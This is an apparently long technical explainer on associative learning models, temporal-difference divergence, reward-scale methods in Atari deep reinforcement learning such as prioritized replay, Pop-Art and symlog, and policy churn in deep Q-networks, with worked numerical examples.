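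George gives the final weights in negative patterning as 2 for the A unit, 2 for the B unit and −2 for the pair's unit. When A appears alone, its own unit contributes 2 and the pair's half-active unit contributes −1, for a total of 1. When both cues appear, the pair's unit contributes −2 and the A and B units contribute 1 each, for a total of 0.

For a pair of cues that the learner has never seen together, an elemental theory, which gives each cue its own association, predicts more than for either cue alone, while configural theory predicts roughly the average of the two. If A and B each predict 1, adding gives 2 for the pair, while configural theory takes half of each and gives 1. *Generality of the summation effect in human causal learning*, by Soto, Vogel and colleagues, describes testing such a pair as one simple way to tell the two approaches apart.

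Rabbits trained to blink at cues from different senses often respond more to two cues together than to one. Pigeons pecking at bright patches on a dark screen generally don't, but they do when the same patches appear on a bright screen. Configural theory can explain this if the background counts as part of each pattern, since a bright background makes the training patterns more similar to the pair.

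Overexpectation is evidence against basic configural theory. On that theory the pair predicts only 1, so a reward of 1 matches the prediction and neither cue should lose value. People in causal-learning experiments with outcomes of varying size have shown both summation and overexpectation.

Retraining experiments support configural theory instead. Suppose an animal learns that A brings a reward of 1 but that A and B together bring nothing. It then learns that B alone brings a reward of 1, and is finally tested on the pair again. Under simple addition, B has a weight of −1 after the first stage and 1 after the second, so the pair should now predict 2. With the extra cue X, B and X share the −1, and the pair should predict 1.5. Configural theory gives 2/3 for the pair, which is less than the 1 it gives for A alone. Rats and pigeons trained this way responded somewhat more to the pair than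 before, but not more than they did to A. Training on B interfered with what they had learned about the pair much less than addition implies.

Researchers have also compared negative patterning with a version in which a third cue, C, appears on every trial. C raises the similarity between the rewarded and unrewarded patterns from 0.5 to 0.67, so configural theory predicts slower learning. The additive theory with an extra cue predicts faster learning, because C also gains weight and the reward predictions for the rewarded patterns rise sooner. The early prediction for the unrewarded trio is therefore larger, and the larger error makes the weight of that theory's extra cue negative more quickly. George recounts that pigeons trained with visual cues learned the version with C more slowly, while rabbits trained with cues from different senses learned it faster.

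One explanation is that cues from the same sense resemble each other more and so interfere with each other's processing. George tested the role of similarity in four experiments with people, using only visual patterns and varying how similar their parts were. People behaved as a modified configural theory predicts when the parts were dissimilar, but the results were closer to elemental theories when the parts were similar. This is the reverse of what the animal results suggest, since the rabbits' behaviour fitted the elemental theory even though their cues came from different senses. George concludes that neither kind of model easily accounts for the whole pattern.

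Another group of models keeps separate elements for each cue but lets them compete for limited attention. In a simplified version, each cue has a strong element that is active whenever the cue is present and a weak one that is active only when the cue appears alone. Training can then give the strong elements a weight of 0 and the weak ones a weight of 1. Cues A and B each predict 1 alone, but together they predict 0 because neither weak element is active. The model stores no unit for the combination, but its features are no longer fixed, because A's contribution depends on which other cues are present.

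Justin Harris and colleagues developed a full model along these lines. George notes that it can explain why adding C slows learning when the cues come from one sense and speeds it up when they come from several. But the model's predictions depend on how strongly the cues suppress each other's elements, which experimenters can seldom measure in advance. Because the model can fit either result after the fact, neither result does much to confirm it.

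A neural network with a hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between the inputs and the output, can construct the missing feature itself. Let A and B be 1 when present and 0 when absent. One hidden unit computes A + B. Another computes A + B − 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network predicts

(first unit) − 2 × (second unit)

For a single cue this is 1 − 0 = 1, for the pair it is 2 − 2 = 0, and with neither cue it is 0. The second unit, like the extra cue X, is active only for the pair and has a weight of −2, but training can produce it without anyone listing the combinations beforehand.

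Dawson shows that a hidden layer isn't necessary, using an output unit whose response rises and then falls as its total input grows. His example network learned exclusive-or in 50 passes through the training data. Its published weights give an output of almost exactly 1 for either cue alone, and about 0.1 for both or neither. The network needs no extra feature because presenting both cues doubles the input, which pushes the unit past its peak response.

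### When the right weights exist but learning misses them

Adding a suitable feature makes the correct predictions possible, but a temporal-difference agent isn't guaranteed to learn them. The agent learns partly from its own later predictions, and updating the prediction for one state also changes the targets for others.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, identified conditions under which this is safe. The weights converge with probability 1 if the agent follows a fixed policy along one endless path and keeps returning to every state, the value function is linear with no redundant features, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. If some set of weights gives exactly the right values, the agent finds it. The full proof is in the journal version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning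 with Function Approximation*.

If no weights are exactly right, the agent may not find the best available ones. For one-step TD, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any weighted sum could achieve. This factor is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The limit is lower for versions of TD that use more actual rewards before relying on a prediction.

The proof depends on counting the error in each state in proportion to how often the agent visits it. On this measure, the gap between two sets of predictions shrinks by at least a factor of γ when each prediction is replaced with the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. This is because in the long run the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, so the predictions used as targets come from the same mix of states that the agent updates. A linear function usually can't match the new predictions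 exactly, but choosing the closest one on the same measure can't widen the gap. So the average update moves the weights towards a single solution.

The guarantee can fail in *off-policy* learning, where the data come from somewhere else, such as records of another agent's behaviour. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any way of sampling states that differs from the agent's own long-run visits, there is some environment and some linear value function for which one-step TD diverges, meaning the weights grow without limit.

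Two states are enough to see how. The value function has one weight, w. It predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second. The agent moves from the first to the second and receives no reward, and no reward ever comes later, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the training data contain only this move. The prediction error is

δ = 0 + γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

The first state's feature is 1, so the update is

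w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

When γ is above 0.5, each update increases the magnitude of w. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 50 updates w is about 107 times its starting value. The error also grows, because each update raises the first prediction toward the second but raises the second by twice as much. Reducing the step size α to 0.01 only slows the growth, and w reaches the same size after about 480 updates.

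If w starts at 0.01, it reaches 1.07 after 50 updates and 115 after 100. A greedy agent choosing between the first state and an option with a steady value of 1 would switch to the first state at update 50. No reward has arrived, so this abrupt shift can't come from overweighting a rare reward.

The growth stops if the agent also learns from what happens after the second state. Suppose the episode ends there with no reward. The second state's error is −2w and its feature is 2, so the update multiplies w by 1 − 4α, or 0.6. One update of each state multiplies w by about 0.66, so w shrinks towards 0 as these updates repeat. An agent learning from its own path makes both updates, because it leaves the second state each time it reaches it. Someone else's records can contain the two transitions in different proportions, and w grows again if the first state gets at least six updates for each update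 of the second.

Removing either of the other ingredients also prevents the growth. An agent that waits for the actual total reward, instead of bootstrapping, has a target of 0 and multiplies w by 0.9 on each update. An agent that stores its predictions in a table keeps the second state's prediction fixed while it updates the first, so the first prediction moves towards 0.99 times the second and stops there. It can still be wrong, but it can't grow without limit. Sutton and Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, shared weights and off-policy data the *deadly triad*.

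Baird's counterexample shows the same failure in a complete environment, where no state is missing from the data. According to Yao's *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023), Leemon Baird proposed it in 1995 to show that one-step TD can diverge. *Chapter11 counterexample* (2018), a programmer's notes on the textbook version, describes seven states in which every reward is 0. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other to one of the first six at random. The policy that collects the data takes the first action with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. The agent has to learn the values of a different policy, which always goes to the seventh state.

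Each of the seven states has its own weight, and all seven share an eighth. The prediction for each of the first six states is twice its own weight plus the shared weight. The prediction for the seventh is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. Setting all eight weights to 0 gives the right values. Suppose instead that every weight starts at 1 except the seventh state's own, which starts at 10. The first six states then have predictions of 3, and the seventh has a prediction of 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. Each of the first six has an error of 8.88, which pushes the shared weight up. The seventh has an error of only −0.12, which pushes it down slightly. As the shared weight rises, the seventh state's prediction rises twice as fast, and the target rises with it.

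The agent can reweight the data to correct for how often each action occurs, but this doesn't change which states it updates. The policy it is learning about would spend nearly all its time in the seventh state, where the updates push the shared weight down, but that state gets only a seventh of the updates. The weights still diverge if the agent replaces its random samples with exact averages over all seven states, so chance isn't the cause. Later methods known as *gradient TD* converge on this example, though Yao reports that they do so very slowly.

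If the value function is nonlinear, even training on data from the agent's own policy may not prevent divergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a smooth nonlinear function for which both the parameters and the predictions diverge under TD. They called the function somewhat contrived and left open whether standard neural networks could fail in the same way.

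## Rare high scores in Atari games

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet scores 10 points and a ghost up to 1,600. An agent that learns the game from screen images uses a deep network to predict future reward. A prediction error of 1,600 changes the network's weights much more than an error of 10, and designers have tried many ways of limiting the difference.

The best-known Atari agent is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. Its network outputs Q(s, a), the predicted value of taking action a in state s. The prediction error is

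δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent computes this maximum with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes from time to time, so that the target doesn't move with every update.

### From a surprise to an update

Suppose training minimises the squared error, ½δ². Plain gradient descent then changes each weight w by

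Δw = α·δ·∂Q(s, a)/∂w

In the same state, an error of 1,600 therefore moves every weight 160 times as far as an error of 10. The ratio applies to errors and not to the rewards themselves. (Van Hasselt and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, give a pellet's score as 25, which would make the ratio 64.)

A network's gradient is reliable only for small steps, so a step size that works for pellets may be far too large for ghosts. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) warn that a large update can move the weights into a region where the errors are high. A designer can shrink the step size until the updates from ghosts are safe, but the agent then learns very little from each pellet.

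DQN averages the gradients of 32 stored events for each update. If the ghost event has an error of 1,600, the other 31 events have errors of 10, and all of them push a weight in the same direction, the ghost event accounts for 84% of the push.

Differences between games are larger still. If every reward in a game doubles, the errors double, and so do the weights in the network's last layer once they have adapted. The gradient for the earlier layers is proportional to the product of the two, so it quadruples. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured gradients while Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, learned 57 Atari games from raw scores. Even without the most extreme 5% of games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size could work for all of them.

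### Replaying the largest surprises

DQN stores its last million steps in a memory and draws from them at random, using each one eight times on average. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing surprising steps more often. The probability of drawing step i is

P(i) = pᵢ^κ ÷ (sum of p^κ over all stored steps)

where the priority pᵢ is the absolute prediction error plus a small constant. If κ = 0, all steps are equally likely, and if κ = 1, the probability is proportional to the priority. In the main experiments κ was 0.6. Since 160^0.6 is about 21, the agent would replay an error of 1,600 about 21 times as often as an error of 10. Each replay also has 160 times the gradient, so the total push is nearly 3,400 times as large. The agent updates the priority after each replay, so the advantage shrinks as it learns to predict the ghost.

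Drawing some steps more often than they occurred distorts the average that the agent learns. To correct this, the agent multiplies each update by an *importance weight*,

wᵢ = (1 ÷ (N·P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored steps. If β = 1, the weights exactly cancel the extra draws. Schaul and colleagues instead raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. They reasoned that a small bias does little harm early on, when the policy and the targets are changing anyway.

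Partial correction matters most for random rewards, because their errors never disappear. Option B in the choice task paid 100 with a probability of 0.005 and was worth 0.5 on average. Suppose the memory contains B's outcomes in the right proportions and all the priorities are up to date. The estimate V then settles where the payouts and the unrewarded choices push equally hard:

0.005·(100 − V)^c = 0.995·V^c, with c = 1 + 0.6·(1 − β)

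| β | Total push of a 1,600 error relative to a 10 error | Estimate for option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,362 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 995 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 399 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 160 | 0.5 |

The estimate stays above 1 until β reaches about 0.75, more than halfway through training. Until then, a greedy agent chooses B over an option that always gives a reward of 1. Overweighting caused by a constant step size faded after each reward, but here it lasts until the correction is nearly complete.

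With full correction, the ghost's total update is still 160 times a pellet's, but the agent now applies it in 21 smaller steps, each about 7.6 times the size of a pellet's. Schaul and colleagues see this as an advantage for deep networks, because the agent recomputes the gradient between steps.

"Prioritized Experience Replay" first tested its method on a task called Blind Cliffwalk, where an agent has to choose the right action n times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and any mistake ends the episode. For n = 16, the memory held 131,070 steps, only one of which had a reward. Prioritized replay learned the correct values with orders of magnitude fewer updates than random replay. Replaying a rare reward more often is clearly useful if the reward is reliable.

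Prioritized replay raised Double DQN's median score across 57 Atari games from 111% to 128%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Each game had only one training run. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose only from 7% to 11%. The agents clipped rewards and errors to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost never had 21 times the replay probability of eating a pellet. The results therefore don't show how prioritized replay would perform with unclipped rewards.

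Schaul and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the rank of each error, so the largest error gets the same priority whether it is 1,600 or 11. They had expected this version to be more robust, but its median was only 113%. They suspected that clipping had already removed the outliers that ranking was meant to handle.

### Adam and an isolated spike

Most deep reinforcement-learning agents adjust their weights with an optimizer that rescales the gradient first. A popular choice is Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient. With the default settings, and leaving out a correction for the start of training and a tiny constant in the denominator, the rule is

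m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
Δw = −η·m ÷ √v

where η is the learning rate. If a huge gradient arrives after a long quiet period, m is about 0.1g and √v is about 0.032 times the size of g. The size of g cancels, and the weight moves by at most about 3.2 learning rates, however large the spike was. A weight whose gradient stays constant moves by one learning rate per update, so the spike counts for about three such steps.

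The spike from a surprising ghost also affects later updates. Suppose it is 160 times the usual gradient. The average m keeps pushing the weight in the same direction for a few dozen updates, and the spike moves it by about 31 times the learning rate in total. The average v fades much more slowly. Just after the spike, √v is 5.2 times its usual value, so the ordinary gradients from pellets move the weight only a fifth as far as before, and the agent learns from pellets more slowly. It takes about 2,100 updates for these gradients to regain even half their usual effect.

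Adam can't change each event's share of a single update, because it divides the combined gradient of all 32 events by the same number. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) report a result consistent with this in *Return-based Scaling*. They divided prediction errors by a typical scale for each game and trained agents on 57 Atari games for a billion frames each. When the network learned one set of values, the rescaling made no meaningful difference, which they attribute to Adam already handling the scale. Plain gradient descent did about as badly as random play at every learning rate they tried.

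However, rescaling each set of values separately improved the scores a great deal when one network learned ten sets at once, with five discount factors and both raw and clipped rewards. Without rescaling, the sets with the largest errors dominated the shared weights.

### Clipping the reward or the error

DQN's designers handled differences in reward scale by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. A pellet and a ghost then both count as 1, so the agent maximises the number of rewards instead of their sum. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues, Double DQN with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets and scored 2,711. With raw rewards and a method called Pop-Art, described below, it learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964. A human tester scored 6,952.

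Clipping rewards can also raise scores. In Time Pilot, the agent with raw rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which brought many points at once. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored 8,339, compared with 4,870 for the unclipped agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

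In 2021 experiments by Schaul and colleagues, clipping gave the highest mean score of all the scaling methods among agents with one set of values, although it makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. They also name Ms. Pac-Man as a game where pursuing clipped rewards can lead to a higher total score. Their agent had a different design from Double DQN, so clipping's effect on the Ms. Pac-Man score seems to depend on the rest of the agent.

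The *Huber loss* leaves the reward unchanged but limits the influence of large errors. It is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, where the gradient stops growing. With a threshold of 1, errors of 10 and 1,600 both have a gradient of 1. DQN clips errors, which has the same effect.

In principle, the agent can still learn that a ghost is worth 1,600 points, but slowly. If it stores its estimates in a table and uses a step size of 0.1, the Huber loss raises an estimate by at most 0.1 per update. Starting from zero, the estimate needs about 16,000 updates to get within a point of 1,600, compared with 71 under squared error. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reject the Huber loss for this reason in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, writing that it makes learning stagnate.

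If rewards are random, the Huber loss also changes the value at which the estimate settles. Each payout of option B pushes the estimate up with a gradient of size 1, and each unrewarded choice pushes it down with a gradient equal to the estimate. The two balance at about 0.005, a hundredth of B's true mean. In the version of the task where B was the better option, worth 2 on average, the estimate would settle at 0.02 and a greedy agent would choose the safe option. The Huber loss therefore stops the agent from overweighting a payout it has just received, but makes it permanently underweight payouts in general.

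### Rescaling the targets

*Pop-Art* keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (target − μ) ÷ σ. The agent uses μ and σ to convert the network's output back, so updating them alone would change the predictions for all states. To keep every prediction unchanged, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer's weights and constant term at the same time.

Pop-Art updates its running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets before the network learns from a new target. If the step size for these updates is b, no normalised target can be larger than √((1 − b)/b). Suppose past targets had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and a target of 1,600 arrives. With b = 0.1, the normalised target is only 3.0, but σ jumps from 10 to 477. An ordinary error then counts for about a fiftieth as much as before, and σ takes about 80 more targets to get close to 10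 again. With b = 0.0001, σ rises only to 19, but the normalised target is 85.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how networks handle rare, large targets. They trained a small network to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into ordinary ones, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. They tuned the step size for each method and repeated the test 50 times. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to stay stable when the large targets appeared, so it barely learned between them. Normalising the targets without preserving the network's predictions allowed a step size ten times as large, but predictions for small numbers got worse after each large target. Pop-Art performed much better than either method.

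Double DQN with Pop-Art and raw rewards did at least as well as the version with clipped rewards on 32 of 57 Atari games. The median difference was close to zero, but some games had much higher or lower scores. The score rose from 5,409 to 49,066 in Centipede and fell from 60,142 to 589 in Star Gunner.

Pop-Art helped more when one agent had to learn all the games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent with Pop-Art reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with raw ones. Without Pop-Art, the same agent reached barely 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with raw ones.

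Return-based scaling is simpler. It divides each prediction error by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E[G²]

R is the reward on one step, G is the total discounted reward from a step onwards, and γ varies because it drops to 0 when an episode ends. The agent estimates these quantities from everything it has seen so far, so a single recent event changes σ less than it would change a short running average, unless that event is a reward much larger than any before it. Schaul and colleagues stress that the agent must include such a reward in the statistics before learning from it, or the update could be enormous.

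Schaul and colleagues found an example in the game Asterix. Its score counter has six digits and resets at 1,000,000, so an agent that plays well enough suddenly receives a reward of −1,000,000. When an agent used Pop-Art, its errors jumped sharply and its performance repeatedly collapsed. With return-based scaling, learning stayed stable. Schaul and colleagues attribute the difference to Pop-Art's shorter memory. However, they had also capped its σ at 1,000 and had not tuned its settings, so a target near −1,000,000 could still have been about −1,000 after scaling. A better-tuned version might have done better.

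### Compressing the target, or classifying it

Dividing all of a game's errors by the same number leaves a ghost's error 160 times a pellet's. A nonlinear function of the target can shrink the ratio. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one such method, based on a square root, as the dominant way of handling raw Atari rewards at the time. DreamerV3, the agent of Hafner and colleagues, compresses large numbers even more with a function called *symlog*:

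symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog of 10 is 2.4 and the symlog of 1,600 is 7.4, so if the agent predicted 0 for both, its error on the ghost would be only about three times its error on the pellet. Symlog hardly changes values near zero. To recover a prediction in points, the agent applies the inverse function, *symexp*.

Like the Huber loss, symlog with squared error gives the wrong answer for random rewards. The network learns the average of the compressed rewards, which for option B is 0.005 × ln(101), or 0.023. The inverse function turns this into a prediction of 0.023 points, about a twentieth of the true mean.

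DreamerV3 avoids the problem by predicting rewards and values through classification. The network assigns a probability to each number in a fixed list, and its prediction is their probability-weighted average. The numbers are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. If a target falls between two of them, training splits the probability between the two. If the neighbouring numbers are 1,500 and 2,000, a target of 1,600 becomes 80% on the first and 20% on the second.

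The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so its size can't exceed 1, whether the reward is for a pellet or a ghost. For option B, the network learns to put a probability of 0.005 on a payout of 100, which gives the correct average of 0.5. A small change in probability can still change the prediction a lot. Moving one percentage point of probability from a reward of 0 to a reward of 1,600 raises the predicted value by 16, more than a pellet is worth.

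In the comparison below, the network initially predicts 0, and the estimates for option B are the values that learning converges to with small steps and random replay.

| Method | Gradient for 1,600 relative to 10 | Estimate for option B (true mean 0.5) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 160 | 0.5 | No step size suits every reward |
| Clipped rewards | 1 | 0.005 | The agent can't tell ghosts from pellets |
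| Huber loss | 1 | 0.005 | Slow learning of large values |
| Pop-Art, slow statistics | up to 160 | about 0.5 | Targets shift as the statistics change |
| Return-based scaling | 160 | 0.5 | Rare rewards still dominate within a game |
| Symlog with squared error | 3.1 | 0.02 | Underestimates random rewards |
| Classification | about 1 | 0.5 | Needs a fixed range of possible values |

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and outscored several specialised agents on the 57 Atari games. When Hafner and colleagues removed its components one at a time on 14 tasks, they found that classification helped on average, but was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others. *Stop Regressing* (2024) applied classification to value functions more widely, including in agents for Atari, chess, Wordle and robotic manipulation.

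DreamerV3 divides advantages by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, or by 1 if that range is less than 1. This prevents a few outliers from shrinking every other update, but rare high returns still have a large influence on the policy. For example, if the range is 100 and one return exceeds its prediction by 1,600, the scaled advantage is 16.

### Reward scale in 2025 and 2026

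Newer agents still use several of these methods. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as a representative agent of its kind and lists symlog targets among the features that stabilise it. *HarmonyDream* (2023) found that even with symlog, DreamerV3's reward-prediction loss could be a hundred times smaller than its image-prediction loss, so the images dominated what its model learned.

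*ARROW* (2026) trains one agent on several Atari games and returns to a simpler method, multiplying each game's rewards by a fixed number, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. During development, the games with the highest returns had dominated the updates, and the agent had learned the others poorly. The multipliers come from agents trained on each game alone, so the method needs prior experience with each game. The reward for a ghost also remains 160 times the reward for a pellet.

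Other recent methods rescale returns as they arrive. *HAEPO* (2025) does this within each batch, and for short tasks it divides each return by the batch's total. In a batch with nine returns of 10 and one of 1,600, the large return would still receive about 95% of the weight. According to *K-Score* (2026), running means and standard deviations become unreliable when the reward distribution changes during learning, as it usually does when the policy improves. *K-Score* replaces them with a Kalman filter, which estimates an underlying signal from noisy measurements.

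Normalising rewards can also do harm. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents to seek influence over their environment and compared normalising rewards throughout training, never normalising them, and varying the amount of normalisation on a schedule. The choice made little difference in continuous-control tasks. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game, agents trained with constant normalisation learned to have significantly less influence, as estimated by their own classifier.

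*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends prioritized replay beyond games to training language models and vision-language models. It starts from the same sampling formula and importance weights that Schaul and colleagues used for Atari.

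## How many actions one update changes

A deep Q-network uses the same weights for every screen of a game, so an update from a batch of 32 stored events can change the agent's preferred action in states unrelated to those events. A 1,600-point reward for eating a ghost can cause such changes by changing the weights a lot. Ordinary batches with no surprising rewards also cause them, far more often than most people who build these agents would have guessed.

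### One state in ten

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much an agent's policy changes from one update to the next. If π is the policy before an update and π′ the policy after it, the change in state s is

W(s) = ½ · (sum of |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)| over all actions)

W is the amount of probability that an update moves from some actions to others in a given state. For a greedy policy, W is 1 if the preferred action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over many states is the fraction of those states where the agent now prefers a different action. Schaul and colleagues call rapid change in the preferred action *policy churn*, because most of it may be unnecessary.

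The experimenters trained two agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. Each agent kept an older copy of its network to supply its training targets. Whenever that copy was exactly one update behind the current network, the experimenters compared the actions the two networks preferred on stored screens.

Each update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for a variant of R2D2, despite the differences between the two agents. Double DQN had 1.7 million weights, used clipped rewards and random replay, and learned from 32 steps per update. The R2D2 variant, whose network has a memory of earlier screens, had 5.5 million weights, used unclipped rewards and prioritized replay, and learned from 2,560 steps per update.

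Each update to Double DQN changes its preferred (greedy) action in roughly 10% of states. Training involves about ten million updates, so the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The answers ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000, compared with a measured value of about one.

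Churn continued after the agents had stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update, although the agent's score was flat and its play arguably perfect. In runs without random exploration, Pong's churn eventually faded. Failed agents can also have low churn. In Freeway, the two of three runs that collapsed to a score of zero had much less churn than the successful one.

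When every update changes the agent's action in 10% of states, abrupt shifts are harder to detect. An important change that affected 3% of states would be hard to find among the 10% that change anyway. The steady 10% doesn't itself count as an abrupt shift, because earlier updates changed the policy just as much.

### How an update in one state reaches another

The gradient ∇V(s) lists how quickly the prediction for state s changes as each weight changes. As in the Atari example, a prediction error δ at s moves the weights by α·δ·∇V(s). If this step is small, the prediction for another state u changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the step. (The inner product of two lists multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results.) This gives

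change in V(u) ≈ α·δ·[∇V(s) · ∇V(u)]

An update at s therefore has a large effect on the prediction at u if both predictions depend on the same weights in the same way. If they depend on separate weights, the inner product is zero and the prediction at u doesn't change. The formula is exact for a linear value function, whose gradients are its fixed features. Applying it to a deep network is the second of the three linear assumptions.

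The same formula applies to the value of an action, Q(u, a). Suppose that in state u an agent predicts 2.00 for going left and 1.98 for going right. The difference between the two highest action values is the *action gap*, here 0.02. The agent then learns from an event in state s, where going right turned out better than predicted. The prediction error is 1 and the step size is 0.01. Suppose the gradient for that event has an inner product of 4 with the gradient of Q(u, right) and 1 with the gradient of Q(u, left).

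The value of going right in u rises by 0.04 to 2.02, and the value of going left rises by 0.01 to 2.01. The greedy action switches from left to right, although the agent has learned nothing about u and neither value has moved by more than about 2%. The increase of 0.01 that the two actions share has no effect on the choice. In general, the action flips when

α·δ·(4 − 1) > action gap

where 4 and 1 are the inner products of this example. With an action gap of 0.5, the agent would need 17 such updates to switch.

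If the old estimates were correct, switching from left to right also loses only 0.02 per visit. The policy can churn while the score stays the same because the states whose actions flip most easily tend to be those where the choice matters least. Schaul and colleagues found this pattern in Catch, a small game where a paddle has to catch a falling ball. They could compute the correct values for this game exactly. Once the agent had mastered it, most of the churn occurred in states where several actions were equally good, such as when the ball was still high up. Where the choice mattered, the greedy action changed less and less often.

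Near ties between action values can cause constant switching even in a table, where there is no spillover. Suppose an agent updates the values of two actions in turn, both actions always give a reward of 10, and the step size is 0.01. One estimate starts at 0 and the other at 0.05. The first update raises the lower estimate to 0.1, above the other, and the next raises the other to 0.15. The preferred action keeps changing on every update, even after thousands of updates, while both estimates rise smoothly towards the correct value. Schaul and colleagues use a similar bandit example to show that the total amount of policy change has no upper limit.

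### Ruling out explanations

The agents were not just switching between actions that do the same thing, although many Atari games have such duplicates. Schaul and colleagues tested this by giving R2D2 three copies of each of its 18 actions, and most of the switches were between different actions, not copies of the same one.

Small gaps between the value of the best action and the values of the others explain more of the churn. Advantage Learning, an algorithm that widens these gaps by lowering the values of all actions except the best one, substantially reduced churn in the five games tested.

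Changes in the data could also cause churn. When an agent's policy changes, the agent visits different states, and training on those states changes the policy again. To break this loop, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then froze a copy of it to play the game. The learning network trained only on the frozen copy's experience, and churn remained high even though the data no longer depended on the learning network's own choices.

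TD learning was another possible cause of the churn because it changes its own targets as it learns. In a further test, the experimenters kept the data fixed and replaced the TD targets with the total rewards that had actually followed each state. This removed bootstrapping and made the task ordinary regression on noisy numbers, but churn stayed at a similar level. TD learning therefore can't be the only cause. It may still have contributed, because bootstrapped targets had already shaped the network's features during the first 50 million frames.

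Freezing all but the last layer of the network had the largest effect, reducing churn dramatically. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the frozen layers' outputs, so the agent had a linear value function with fixed features. Training two layers brought back much of the churn, and training more layers increased it further. A network with one trainable layer also has fewer weights to change, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fixed features from that of reduced capacity.

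Schaul and colleagues propose that high churn requires both a nonlinear function, whose every update can affect all states and actions, and noisy updates, whether the noise comes from small batches, large step sizes, random targets or changing data. To test whether a nonlinear network alone was enough, they examined one trained to recognise handwritten digits. Over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, its predictions changed by the equivalent of about ten label switches per image, or 0.1% to 1% per update. They measured this with predicted probabilities instead of greedy choices, which tends to give lower figures, so the comparison with Double DQN is only rough. They present the two-part explanation as the most likely one and don't claim to have proved it.

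### When the features move

In a deep network, each update also changes the gradients that the formula relies on. A small example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit. The network computes w·x + b, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies by v to give the prediction. The weights are v = 2, w = 1 and b = −0.2. In state s, the input x is 1, so the prediction is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. In state u, x is 0, so w·x + b is −0.2 and the prediction is 0. A tiny change in any weight would leave w·x + b negative and the prediction at 0, so the gradient of V(u) is zero for every weight. According to the formula, learning about s will therefore never affect u.

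Now suppose the target for s is 6.6, so the error is 5. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises v to 2.4, w to 2 and b to 0.8. This turns the unit on in state u, and V(u) jumps from 0 to 1.92. A smaller step size only delays the problem, as the table shows for 0.01.

| Update at s | V(s) afterwards | Inner product before the update | Forecast change in V(u) | Actual change in V(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
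| 1 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 4.66 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The forecast is right for the first two updates, wrong for the third and accurate again after that. The last weight multiplies the unit's output, which is the feature here, and by the third update this feature has changed enough to connect two states that were separate before. Someone who measured the inner product only at the start would have missed this change.

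*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) gives a general expression for how an update changes the inner product. This change depends on the network's second derivatives, which describe how its gradients respond to changes in the weights and are zero for a linear value function. TD learning adds further terms because the update also changes its target.

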